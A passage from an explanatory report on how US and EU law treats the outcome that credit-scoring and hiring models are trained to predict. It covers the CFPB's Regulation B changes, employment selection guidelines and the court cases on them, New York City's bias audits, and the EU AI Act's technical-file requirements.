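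In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the law. It points out that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action, while ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. It adds that fear of liability could push lenders to consider race when they design policies, and could discourage cheaper or more innovative policies. Opponents replied that Congress did intend to cover effects. A 1976 Senate report states that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cites employment cases on disparate impact as a guide. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues found general agreement that ECOA allowed such claims, and wrote that federal courts had consistently upheld this since the 1980s. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows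 them.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies that sell statistical analysis and software, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

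Lenders still face some liability for discriminatory effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* lists the remaining sources of liability as the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, along with state laws and private lawsuits. But for the card issuer in the example, the CFPB now has no reason under ECOA to question the 30-day definition, as long as the issuer didn't choose it to exclude a group.

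| | EU bank-capital models | US lending models, under federal rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the firm disclose the target? | The law sets it | Not to applicants; examiners can see it in a bank's records |
| Must the firm justify it? | No, but the bank must show that it applies the definition correctly | Not as a rule; guidance recommends documenting key modelling choices |
| Does anyone compare it with alternatives? | Not for an individual bank | Only if the bank chooses to |
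| Can the regulator order a change? | Yes, the supervisor can refuse or withdraw permission to use the model | Only through general powers over unlawful or unsafe practices |

The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on granting loans include recommendations on data quality and bias in automated models. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that score individual borrowers.

### What examiners changed when they looked for alternatives

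The CFPB examined scoring models for disparate impact until shortly before the policy changed. In a January 2025 edition of its *Supervisory Highlights*, it described reviews of credit card lenders whose models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Examiners used open-source software to build alternative models and found signs that the lenders could reduce the disparities while keeping similar predictive performance. They told the lenders to test their models for disparate impact, identify the business needs the models served, and look for less discriminatory alternatives.

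A lender that has to identify a business need comes close to having to justify its target. If it named "avoiding losses" as the need, it would have some difficulty explaining why its model predicted 30-day lateness. But software of this kind normally changes which features a model uses, or how heavily it weights them, without changing the outcome it predicts.

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, show formally what such a search leaves out. They describe a lender that chooses a model *f* and input data *x* to maximize its private benefit, within a limit on disparities in both approval rates and accuracy. To explain why equal approval rates aren't enough, they imagine a machine that tosses a weighted coin for applicants from one group who have no credit history. It could approve equal shares of both groups, but those applicants would be approved or rejected by chance, however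 reliable they were.

Their framework puts borrowers who would repay in a positive class and those who would default in a negative class. The search varies *f* and *x* but takes these classes as given. To cover the target, it would also have to vary *y*, the outcome that the model predicts. Ana's case shows why that could matter. Her predicted risk of 20% is correct for the 30-day target, so a search over models can help her only by making the prediction less accurate. Switching to the 90-day target gets her a card without any loss of accuracy on that target, and it also brings the model closer to predicting the events that cost the issuer money.

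The best-documented search at a lender was at Upstart, an online company whose models help banks make personal loans. In 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, a statement that it didn't intend to take enforcement action over the company's model. In return, Upstart agreed to report on its applications, decisions and how its model affected access to credit. Critics objected to the model's use of education data. According to Kumar and colleagues, advocacy groups also complained that the CFPB hadn't tried to replicate the company's fair-lending analysis.

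In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it looked for alternative models that would reduce the gap. By the final report, the monitor and the company were at an impasse over how much accuracy a fairer model could lose and still meet Upstart's business needs.

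That disagreement makes sense only if both sides accept the same measure of accuracy. Both compared models by how well they predicted loan performance, so the search varied the model and its inputs but not the target. Nobody tested whether a different definition of a bad loan would have narrowed the gap with less loss of accuracy. The monitor also could not impose an alternative, because Upstart had agreed to the review voluntarily.

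### Earnest and the decisions of past underwriters

Massachusetts came closer to challenging a target in July 2025, when Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college as an input. It also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status.

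Another allegation was that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. The college default rate is a feature, so Earnest could remove it and leave the rest of the model in place. Past decisions pose a different problem when they serve as labels, because an accuracy test then measures how closely the model reproduces past underwriters' judgments, including their prejudices.

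Past lending decisions are a tempting target because the records are complete. Every past application ended in a yes or a no, whereas repayment records exist only for people who got loans, and a student loan can take years to default. A new lender might have thousands of decisions on file and very few defaults. CarCorp had the opposite problem in the car-finance study because it wanted dealers' decisions and couldn't get them.

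The settlement required Earnest to set up fair-lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its models. The state didn't prescribe a different outcome for Earnest to predict. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether training on past decisions was unlawful in itself. The case shows that a state can raise the issue regardless of what the CFPB does, although a nationwide lender may then face different demands in different states.

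### The lenders' case for choosing their own objective

Lenders have a stronger claim to choose their own target than the hospital in the earlier example, because a lender that defines a bad loan carelessly loses money. An industry group argued to the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to drop policies that needlessly hinder such lending.

Lenders' products also differ. A 90-day test over two years may suit a credit card, but it would be slow for a loan due in a month. A lender to high-risk customers may set its prices to allow for some late payments, so a definition from a bank with low-risk customers would label many of that lender's profitable customers as bad. Caro and Nelson add that the criteria for disparate impact are so vague that lenders can be sure of complying only by being inefficiently cautious.

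The argument about incentives is much stronger for loans a lender makes than for loans it refuses. The card issuer's accounts show defaults but not the $180 it would have earned from a customer like Ana. The issuer could use a poor definition of a bad loan for years and see only that the people it accepted were paying on time. Competition may help if another lender notices customers like Ana, but not if every lender buys scores that predict the same target.

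A lender's interests can also differ from its borrowers'. The profit model ranks Ben higher because he pays $700 in interest and fees, and he has a 7% chance of getting into serious difficulty. Among 100 customers like him, the income from 93 more than covers the issuer's losses on the seven who default, but the loan may have made those seven worse off. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit limits this kind of reasoning somewhat by requiring lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. That makes profit hard to defend as the only target, though the directive doesn't specify a better one.

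The best evidence about targets would come from lending to some people the model would reject. Caro and Nelson suggest three ways to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid: approving some by lottery as part of fair-lending examinations, looking at how they repaid other kinds of debt, and looking at how they fared with competing lenders. A lottery would be especially useful for comparing targets, because the lender would have records of lateness, losses and profit for the same random group. It would also cost money, and according to the FDIC's manual, lenders use reject inference because making loans just to improve a model would be too expensive and could harm the bank.

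An easier check is to have a lender score its existing customers using a second definition of a bad loan, then report who would have been refused under each definition. This would still miss the people the lender never accepted. But a supervisor wouldn't have to decide which definition was right, and European banks with capital models already record 90-day defaults, so they would need no new data.

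## Employment regulators: a long-standing duty to justify the criterion

US employers have had less freedom to define a good worker than US lenders have to define a bad loan, which is largely up to the lender. If a hiring test excludes one race or sex more than another, federal guidelines dating from 1978 call for the employer to explain which measure of job performance the test predicts and why that measure matters. The idea came from psychologists, who were debating such measures long before employers used machine learning in hiring. By late 2026, the federal government had largely stopped enforcing the guidelines and was preparing to repeal them.

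### The criterion problem

Psychologists check a hiring test against a criterion, a later measure of job performance, and they call the difficulty of finding a decent one the criterion problem. During the Second World War, American military psychologists wanted to pick men who would fly well in combat, but they mostly checked their tests against who passed flight training, because those results were easy to get. John Jenkins, a wartime Navy psychologist, complained in *Validity for What?* (1946) that his profession had treated criteria as "given of God or just to be found lying about".

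In *Personnel Selection* (1949), Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything that makes someone a success in a job. Nobody ever records it. Psychologists call a recorded criterion deficient if it leaves out part of the job, and contaminated if it also measures something else. The number of parcels a worker sorts per hour is deficient because it leaves out damage to parcels, and contaminated because it goes up for anyone the supervisor puts on the newest machine.

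Supervisors' ratings are a common criterion, and supervisors often disagree. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlated at only 0.52 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes a test look worse than it is, so psychologists often correct for it:

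corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

If test scores correlate with ratings at 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.25 / √0.52, or about 0.35. The formula treats whatever the supervisors agree on as real performance. If they all mark older employees down, their ratings become more consistent, and the correction does not remove the bias.

### A paper mill and a police academy

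The criterion problem became a legal one after *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court held that Title VII barred these requirements because they disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to job performance. Employers with similar tests now needed evidence about performance, so someone had to decide how to measure it.

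*Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975) concerned a paper mill in North Carolina that used two kinds of intelligence test to fill its skilled jobs. Black employees sued, and shortly before the trial the company hired a psychologist to show that the tests were job-related. His study covered 105 current employees, all but four of them white. Within each group of jobs, two supervisors compared the employees in pairs and chose the one who did the better job. The employees they preferred had higher test scores in some job groups, but in others there was no significant relationship.

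The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, largely because of the criterion. Nobody had told the supervisors what "better" meant, so one might have judged speed and another safety, and the Court doubted that any of them had applied a "focused and stable body of criteria". Nor had anyone analysed what skills the jobs needed. The Court also objected that the study covered experienced, mostly white workers in senior jobs, while the company was testing younger and often non-white applicants for junior ones. A data scientist today would call this unrepresentative data, which would have been a problem even with a good criterion.

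A year later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court was much more lenient. Police recruits in Washington, DC had to pass Test 21, a test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The police could show that higher scorers did better in the academy's written exams, but had no evidence that they made better police officers.

Washington v. Davis is famous for holding that a law doesn't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. But the Court also accepted police academy results as a criterion for judging the hiring test, reasoning that recruits needed some verbal skill to get through training. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that a link between two written tests might show only that some people are good at written tests, and that nobody had established that the academy's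 exams measured anything a police officer needed.

The Court had therefore rejected a vague judgement of people's actual work but accepted a precise score from a course that might not resemble that work. An employer could reasonably have concluded that a precise proxy was legally safer than a vaguer measure more relevant to the job.

### What the 1978 guidelines require

The EEOC and three other federal bodies closed some of that gap in 1978 with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2000) lists three acceptable kinds of evidence. A content study shows that the test is a sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict a measure of performance, so it is the natural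 choice for most machine-learning tools.

Under section 14 of the rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), which covers the choice of that measure, an employer should first review what the job involves. A criterion is relevant to the extent that it represents "critical or important job duties, work behaviors or work outcomes". The employer should consider possible bias in choosing and applying the criterion, and take care over rating methods and the instructions to raters. The same rules, as published by the Department of Labor, also require employers to examine every criterion measure for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores. The supervisors' rankings at Albemarle would have met almost none of these standards.

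The guidelines also address the weakness in *Davis* by requiring an employer that uses training results to show that the training is relevant. The employer must either compare the training's content with the job or show that people who do well in training go on to do well at work.

An employer can use production rates, error rates, lateness, absence or length of service as a criterion without a full job analysis, provided it can show why the measure matters to its business. Personnel offices often already have these figures, which makes them tempting targets for a model, but they can be bad ones. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* describes a tool that looks for applicants likely to have excellent attendance. The tool may learn to avoid people who are ill or might become pregnant, using patterns in the data that the employer can't recognise.

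The employer must document its choice of criterion. Its records should give the reasons for the choice, describe every criterion on which it collected data, and include any appraisal forms and instructions to raters. The employer also can't rely on the vendor's assurances, because Section 9, in the Code of Federal Regulations, rules out promotional literature and sellers' credentials as evidence that a test is valid.

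One of the safeguards can fail when the criterion is biased. The guidelines call a test unfair if one group scores lower and its job performance isn't correspondingly lower. Because the employer measures job performance with the criterion, bias in the criterion can hide an unfair test. If managers underrate women, a test that reproduces their ratings will give women lower scores, and it will look fair because women's ratings are lower too. The only protection is the earlier duty to look for bias in the ratings.

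The guidelines apply to the criterion in the validation study, which can differ from the outcome the vendor trained its model to predict. A study can therefore test the target, as with medical devices. For example, a vendor might train a model on performance appraisals and validate it against sales.

### When the duty begins

Employers don't have to justify a criterion until their test has an adverse impact. Under the usual rule of thumb, that means one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 30 men and 20 women pass. The ratio is 20 / 30 = 0.67, so the employer would need evidence that the test is valid. If 24 women passed, the ratio would be 0.8, and the employer normally wouldn't need that evidence under the guidelines, although a court could still find an adverse impact on other evidence.

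Vendors can therefore adjust a model until the ratio reaches 0.8, for instance by dropping features that separate men from women, while keeping the same target. Some women benefit, but the model may still choose the wrong candidates of both sexes, and neither the vendor nor the employer has to explain what it predicts.

If a test has an adverse impact and the employer can't defend it, a court can forbid its use and award back pay. The EEOC can investigate a private employer and try to negotiate, but it has to go to court to force a change. The guidelines aren't binding law, but they mattered because judges tended to follow them.

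### What hiring-software vendors disclose

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined what 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments said publicly about their products. Many vendors tailored their models to each client, often using data about the client's current employees, so one product could have a different target for each client. The vendors disclosed little about how they validated their models. Those that described how they dealt with bias tended to focus on group selection rates, as the four-fifths rule encourages.

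The vendor pymetrics assessed candidates with computer games and, unlike most vendors, let outsiders examine its code. It trained models to distinguish a client's successful employees from a broader pool of people who had played the games, then adjusted the models to meet the four-fifths rule. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe how they checked whether the software worked as pymetrics claimed on fairness, including whether mistakes or tampering could get a biased model past the checks. The software largely passed the audit.

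The audit didn't cover whether the games predicted performance, or whether the employees whom clients picked as successful really were. A model trained on a company's favourite employees could therefore pass, as long as it selected men and women at similar rates. This narrow scope matters more here than the fact that pymetrics paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

HireVue, which sells video interviews, has since described training its models on a different kind of target, the scores that trained evaluators give candidates' recorded answers for particular skills. HireVue can write instructions for the evaluators and measure how often they agree, which deals with one of the complaints in *Albemarle*. Because the model predicts how an evaluator would score an interview, an employer still needs separate evidence that people with high scores do the job well.

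Newer tools may have no target variable. An employer can ask a language model to compare a CV with a job description and give it a mark out of ten, without training a model on data about past employees. The guidelines would still apply if the marks had an adverse impact, and the employer would have to find a criterion afterwards.

*Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025), a review of 212 publications, notes that employers can never evaluate the people they turn away. Psychologists can correct a validation study for this statistically, but the correction relies on assumptions about applicants the employer never saw at work.

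### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The audit covers only the first step of a disparate impact case. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the most-selected group. The audit omits the next step, in which an employer has to show that its test is job-related. The law defines a bias audit as a test for disparate impact, and auditors can calculate selection rates without learning how a tool works. The audits are therefore cheap and easy to compare, and they avoid disputes over trade secrets. However, a tool that predicts sales and one that predicts managers' opinions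 could receive identical audit results.

Even the rates can mislead when a tool scores people instead of picking them, because the auditor then counts the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women do so. The ratio is 45 / 55 = 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4 / 16 = 0.25.

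The law comes closest to addressing the target variable in its requirement for a separate notice, which must tell candidates what job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Listing "communication skills" would probably satisfy this requirement, but it wouldn't tell candidates whether the tool had been trained on customer complaints, appraisals or someone's impression of an interview.

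Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audits and notices. The students found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply.

The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Most applicants can't know that a tool rejected them, so few complaints is weak evidence that employers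 are complying. Better enforcement would lead employers to publish more selection rates, but it wouldn't lead them to disclose their models' target variables.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC began to apply the older rules to AI. In May 2023 it issued guidance on adverse impact in hiring software, but it removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. After the April 2025 executive order on disparate impact, the agency told staff to close, by the end of September, all pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported.

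The main challenge to the guidelines came on 9 June 2026 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions federal agencies normally follow. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office concluded that the guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution because they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to the employers' likely intent. It argued that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, as when New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court.

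The office also argues in the opinion that the guidelines require far more documentation than Title VII does, because they list 34 essential items for a criterion-related study. The burden is a fair concern, since few small employers could produce such a study without hiring a specialist. But only four of the 34 items are about the criterion, and an employer that knows why it chose its measure could answer most of them in a few pages.

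The office's proposed replacement for the guidelines matters more for targets. The office treats selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and says employers must have "significant latitude to define" their business goals. Anyone who proposes an alternative must prove that it would serve the employer's purpose equally well, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

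An employer might predict appraisal scores, and a rejected applicant might argue that it should predict sales instead. The employer can reply that it values managers' opinions. It can also say that the alternative is less effective, because a model trained on sales will almost certainly be worse at predicting appraisals. Reasonable people disagree about whether sales are the better measure of a good employee. Under this reading of the law, a challenge to the target would hardly ever succeed.

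Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it began its work on AI, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks the Civil Rights Act subjects any screening device to one question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Other former officials have called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

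Courts don't have to accept the opinion, and it doesn't change Title VII. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, and that judges may keep using the guidelines' principles even after a repeal. An employer that throws away its validation records could later need them. Repeal would reduce employers' paperwork, but it would also take away some of their protection by removing the agreed method of proving that a test is job-related.

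The EEOC planned to issue the repeal in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, without inviting public comment. The repeal would cover only the EEOC's interpretation, so other agencies that adopted the guidelines would have to act separately. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. OPM's predecessor helped write the guidelines and developed Test 21.

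The records that reveal adverse impact are also at risk. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual form on which larger employers report their staff by race, sex and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and said the burden on employers outweighed the benefit. The form covers employees but not applicants, so its data can suggest a problem with a hiring test but can't establish one.

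A separate plan could do more damage by ending employers' duty to record how each selection procedure affects different groups. Without those records, an applicant would struggle to show an adverse impact, and the employer would never have to defend its criterion. The duty remains for now, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the White House's regulatory office had renewed approval for the record-keeping until June 2029.

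### State rules

California has kept more of the older approach. Its employment regulations adopt the Uniform Guidelines by name, so the federal repeal wouldn't by itself remove them from state law. Since October 2025, the regulations have also specifically covered automated decisions, and employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. For a model trained on a company's own staff, that should include the labels. An investigator could then find out what the model predicts, even if the vendor says only that it finds "high-potential talent".

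Under the same regulations, courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results, but the regulations don't prescribe a test of the target. Separate privacy rules will apply to employers' automated decisions from January 2027. They will require larger California businesses to tell people what kind of output a system produces and how the business uses it. As with health-records software, a business could probably describe the output as a suitability score without saying what the system was trained to predict.

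As passed, Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers to give employers documentation on a system's purpose, intended outputs, training data and evaluation. It also required employers to assess the risk of discrimination and record how they measured the system's performance. The Act didn't specifically require the assessment to discuss the target variable, though a thorough one might well have. Lawmakers postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 and kept working on a narrower replacement.

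Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also tell applicants and employees when they use AI for these decisions. Under the Illinois law, as under federal law, a case starts with the effect on people, and the target variable is likely to come up only when an employer defends itself.

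### What lawsuits have revealed

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for, but the best-known cases have so far revealed little about target variables. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Those rulings settled who could be sued and who could join the case, and the judge didn't have to decide whether the software measured anything relevant to the jobs.

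The allegations suggest two kinds of target. According to the court papers, one Workday tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement, so it may not predict any recorded outcome. Mobley alleges that another learns from an employer's past rejections of candidates. If so, its target is the employer's past decisions, and Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of using the same kind of target. Workday denies that its products discriminate.

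The Justice Department's opinion has less bearing on the surviving collective claim, because that claim concerns age and the opinion explicitly leaves age discrimination aside. However, the age discrimination statute gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, so Workday's customers might be able to defend a criterion that would have failed under the Uniform Guidelines.

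In a suit filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs say Eightfold AI scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so applicants should be able to see them and correct mistakes. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would get access to the information about them, but they might not learn what Eightfold counts as success, just as borrowers who see their credit reports don't learn how the lender defines a bad loan.

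In 2023 the EEOC reached its first settlement over automated hiring, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case involved no learned target, and a rule like this is easy to recognise as discrimination once somebody sees it. A model that predicts managers' opinions of applicants could have much the same effect without such a rule if those managers prefer younger people.

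### The four review questions

An employer's duty to justify the criterion depends on whether a test has an adverse impact and on who enforces the law. In the EU, employers must justify indirect discrimination in national courts, and the AI Act will add duties for hiring tools.

| | Uniform Guidelines, after adverse impact | Federal enforcement in late 2026 | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
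| Must the firm disclose the target? | Yes, the validation records must describe the criterion; a different training target may stay hidden | The record-keeping duty remains, but the EEOC plans to end it | No, only what the tool assesses |
| Must the firm justify it? | Yes, by its importance to the job | Not unless it is irrational or arbitrary, in the Justice Department's view | No |
| Does anyone compare it with alternatives? | The employer must look at alternative tests, but not alternative criteria | Only if a challenger proposes an alternative that serves the employer's goal equally well | No |
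| Can the regulator order a change? | Only through a court, which can forbid the test | In theory, through a court | No, though the city can fine employers that skip the audit or notices |

The guidelines require an employer to describe every criterion on which it collected data, including any it decided not to use, so the third answer is closer to a yes than it looks. If a company had recorded both sales and appraisals for the employees in its study, a reviewer would see both and could ask how the shortlist would have changed if the company had used the other criterion. The reviewer could not make that comparison if the company had recorded only appraisals.

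## Cross-sector AI laws and standards that ask what a system is built to optimise

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a US employer has to explain its criterion only once a test has an adverse impact. The EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors, will require a similar explanation from suppliers of hiring or credit models in Europe before a model goes on the market, whatever its results. Each supplier will have to prepare a technical file that covers "what the system is designed to optimise for". Few laws come this close to mentioning the choice of target explicitly.

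The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first includes uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The second consists of AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. An employer that builds a hiring model for its own use also counts as a provider.

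The EU AI Act could cover some software that FDA doesn't review. If a European public health service used predicted costs to decide who got extra care, the software would probably be high-risk because it controls access to a public service, even if it wasn't a medical device. The high-risk category doesn't include banks' capital models, for which EU law already defines default.

### What Article 10 requires of the data

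The European Commission's *Article 10*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists the matters that a provider's data practices must cover. Several of them bear on the target:

- the relevant design choices
- where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody originally collected them
- data preparation, including labelling
- assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent"
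- possible biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and measures to deal with them.

The item on assumptions comes close to requiring providers to name the construct, since a provider that trains a model on appraisal scores has to state what it takes those scores to measure. The item on origins could also reveal problems with the scores, because managers who wrote appraisals to settle bonuses may have had reasons to be generous or harsh. The reference to later inputs matters for hiring, since an employer that follows its model will afterwards have appraisals only for the people the model recommended.

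However, Article 10 requires a provider to formulate its assumptions and doesn't explicitly require it to test them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. Appraisal scores that match the managers' own forms are free of errors in the ordinary sense. Their relevance depends on the intended purpose, which the provider writes. The wording matters, as it does for a medical device's intended use, because a provider that claims only to predict appraisals is much harder to challenge than one that claims to find people who will do the job well.

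Providers may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to test their assumptions across groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, restates their permission to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where other data isn't enough. It extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems but doesn't require them to look for bias.

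### What goes into the technical file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the contents of the file. The phrase about optimisation appears in a long list of design details, and a provider could read it in at least three ways. An engineer might name the loss function, and a sales department might name the business goal, such as "quality of hire". The useful answer is the recorded outcome, for example whether an employee's first appraisal score was at least 4 out of 5, because the other two answers would be true of a model trained on almost any outcome.

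Other parts of the annex make it harder for the provider to omit the outcome the model predicts. The provider must describe its key design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the groups the system will be used on. It must also describe its labelling procedures where relevant, the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and why its performance metrics are appropriate. An authority could reasonably argue that a provider can't explain the rationale for a predictive model without naming what it predicts. But the annex doesn't specifically require the provider to list the outcomes it considered and rejected.

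The European Commission has to design a simplified form for smaller companies. The amendment extends this option beyond small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff, so it could cover many hiring-software vendors. The form may produce clearer answers than the full annex if it has a box for the recorded outcome, but companies could leave the target out of the file if the form has a box only for the system's purpose.

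### Two entries for the same hiring model

Suppose a vendor builds a model to rank applicants for call-centre jobs and trains it on 3,000 current employees. An employee's label is 1 if their first annual appraisal score was at least 4 out of 5. For 600 of them, the company also has call scores, which specialists gave after listening to recorded calls. Here are two ways the vendor might fill in the file, with invented figures.

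| Point to cover | Inadequate entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is designed to optimise for | Quality of hire. Training minimises log loss. | The chance that an employee's line manager gives them at least 4 out of 5 after 12 months. |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Appraisals reflect job performance. | We use appraisals to measure how well staff solve customers' problems. Managers also use them to set bonuses, and the form gives credit for accepting extra shifts. |
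| Rationale | Appraisals are standard in the industry. | Call scores are a more direct measure, but we have them for only 600 employees. Among those employees, the two measures correlate at 0.45. |
| Labelling procedure | The personnel department supplied the labels. | 140 managers wrote the appraisals, after an hour's training. Nobody checked whether they applied the same standard. |
| Possible bias | Accuracy is within two percentage points for men and women. | Among staff with equal call scores, part-time staff get appraisals 0.4 points lower on average. Three-quarters of part-time staff are women. |
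| Appropriateness of the metric | The AUC is 0.80, above our minimum of 0.75. | The AUC of 0.80 is for predicting appraisals. For predicting above-average call scores, it is 0.66. |

Almost everything in the inadequate column could be true, and a busy reader might find it reassuring. The column describes a model as accurate for both sexes without identifying what it predicts. Its only substantive claim about the target, that appraisals reflect job performance, is given without evidence.

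The adequate entry would put pressure on the vendor to change the model. For example, of two employees who handle calls equally well, the full-time one could get a score of 4.2 and the label 1, while the part-time one gets 3.8 and the label 0. Once the vendor has recorded this gap, it must take appropriate measures against it under Article 10. It could remove the credit for extra shifts from the scores, pay specialists to listen to more calls, or train the model on the call scores it already has.

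Even the adequate entry doesn't show who would have been shortlisted under the other target. The vendor could find out by training a second model on the 600 call scores and comparing the two models' top 50 applicants. The comparison would be rough with so few employees, but it would show whether the choice of target mattered much. The Act doesn't clearly require the vendor to make this comparison.

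Honesty also puts vendors at legal risk. A vendor that writes the adequate entry gives an investigator evidence of possible sex discrimination, which it would not have if it had never compared appraisals with calls. How vendors respond to this risk will depend on whether anybody reads the file.

### Who reads the file

The provider is the first to review a hiring or credit system under the EU AI Act. *Article 43* (European Commission) requires providers of these systems to follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Under *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider checks its quality management system and technical file against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration that the system complies.

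National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can ask for the file later. For banks, this will usually be the financial supervisor. The amendment lets bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law request the file through the surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary. An equality body investigating the call-centre model could therefore learn that it predicts appraisals, whereas few claimants in the American hiring cases have managed to establish what the model they challenged predicts.

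The European Commission's AI Office will supervise some systems itself, including many developed by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on. If a company that makes a language model also sells a hiring tool based on it, the AI Office can demand access to the tool and an explanation of how it works.

Applicants and borrowers have no general right to see the file. Employers and lenders that buy a system get instructions for use, which must cover its purpose and accuracy but needn't specify the recorded outcome used as the target. A buyer that wants to know the target would be wise to require its disclosure in the contract.

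Outside assessors will review the documentation for many medical devices, because their makers already need approval from a notified body. The amendment makes the AI Act's requirements part of that assessment. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, assessors examine the technical file. If a system fails the training data requirements, a paragraph of the annex that also applies to devices requires the provider to retrain it before applying again.

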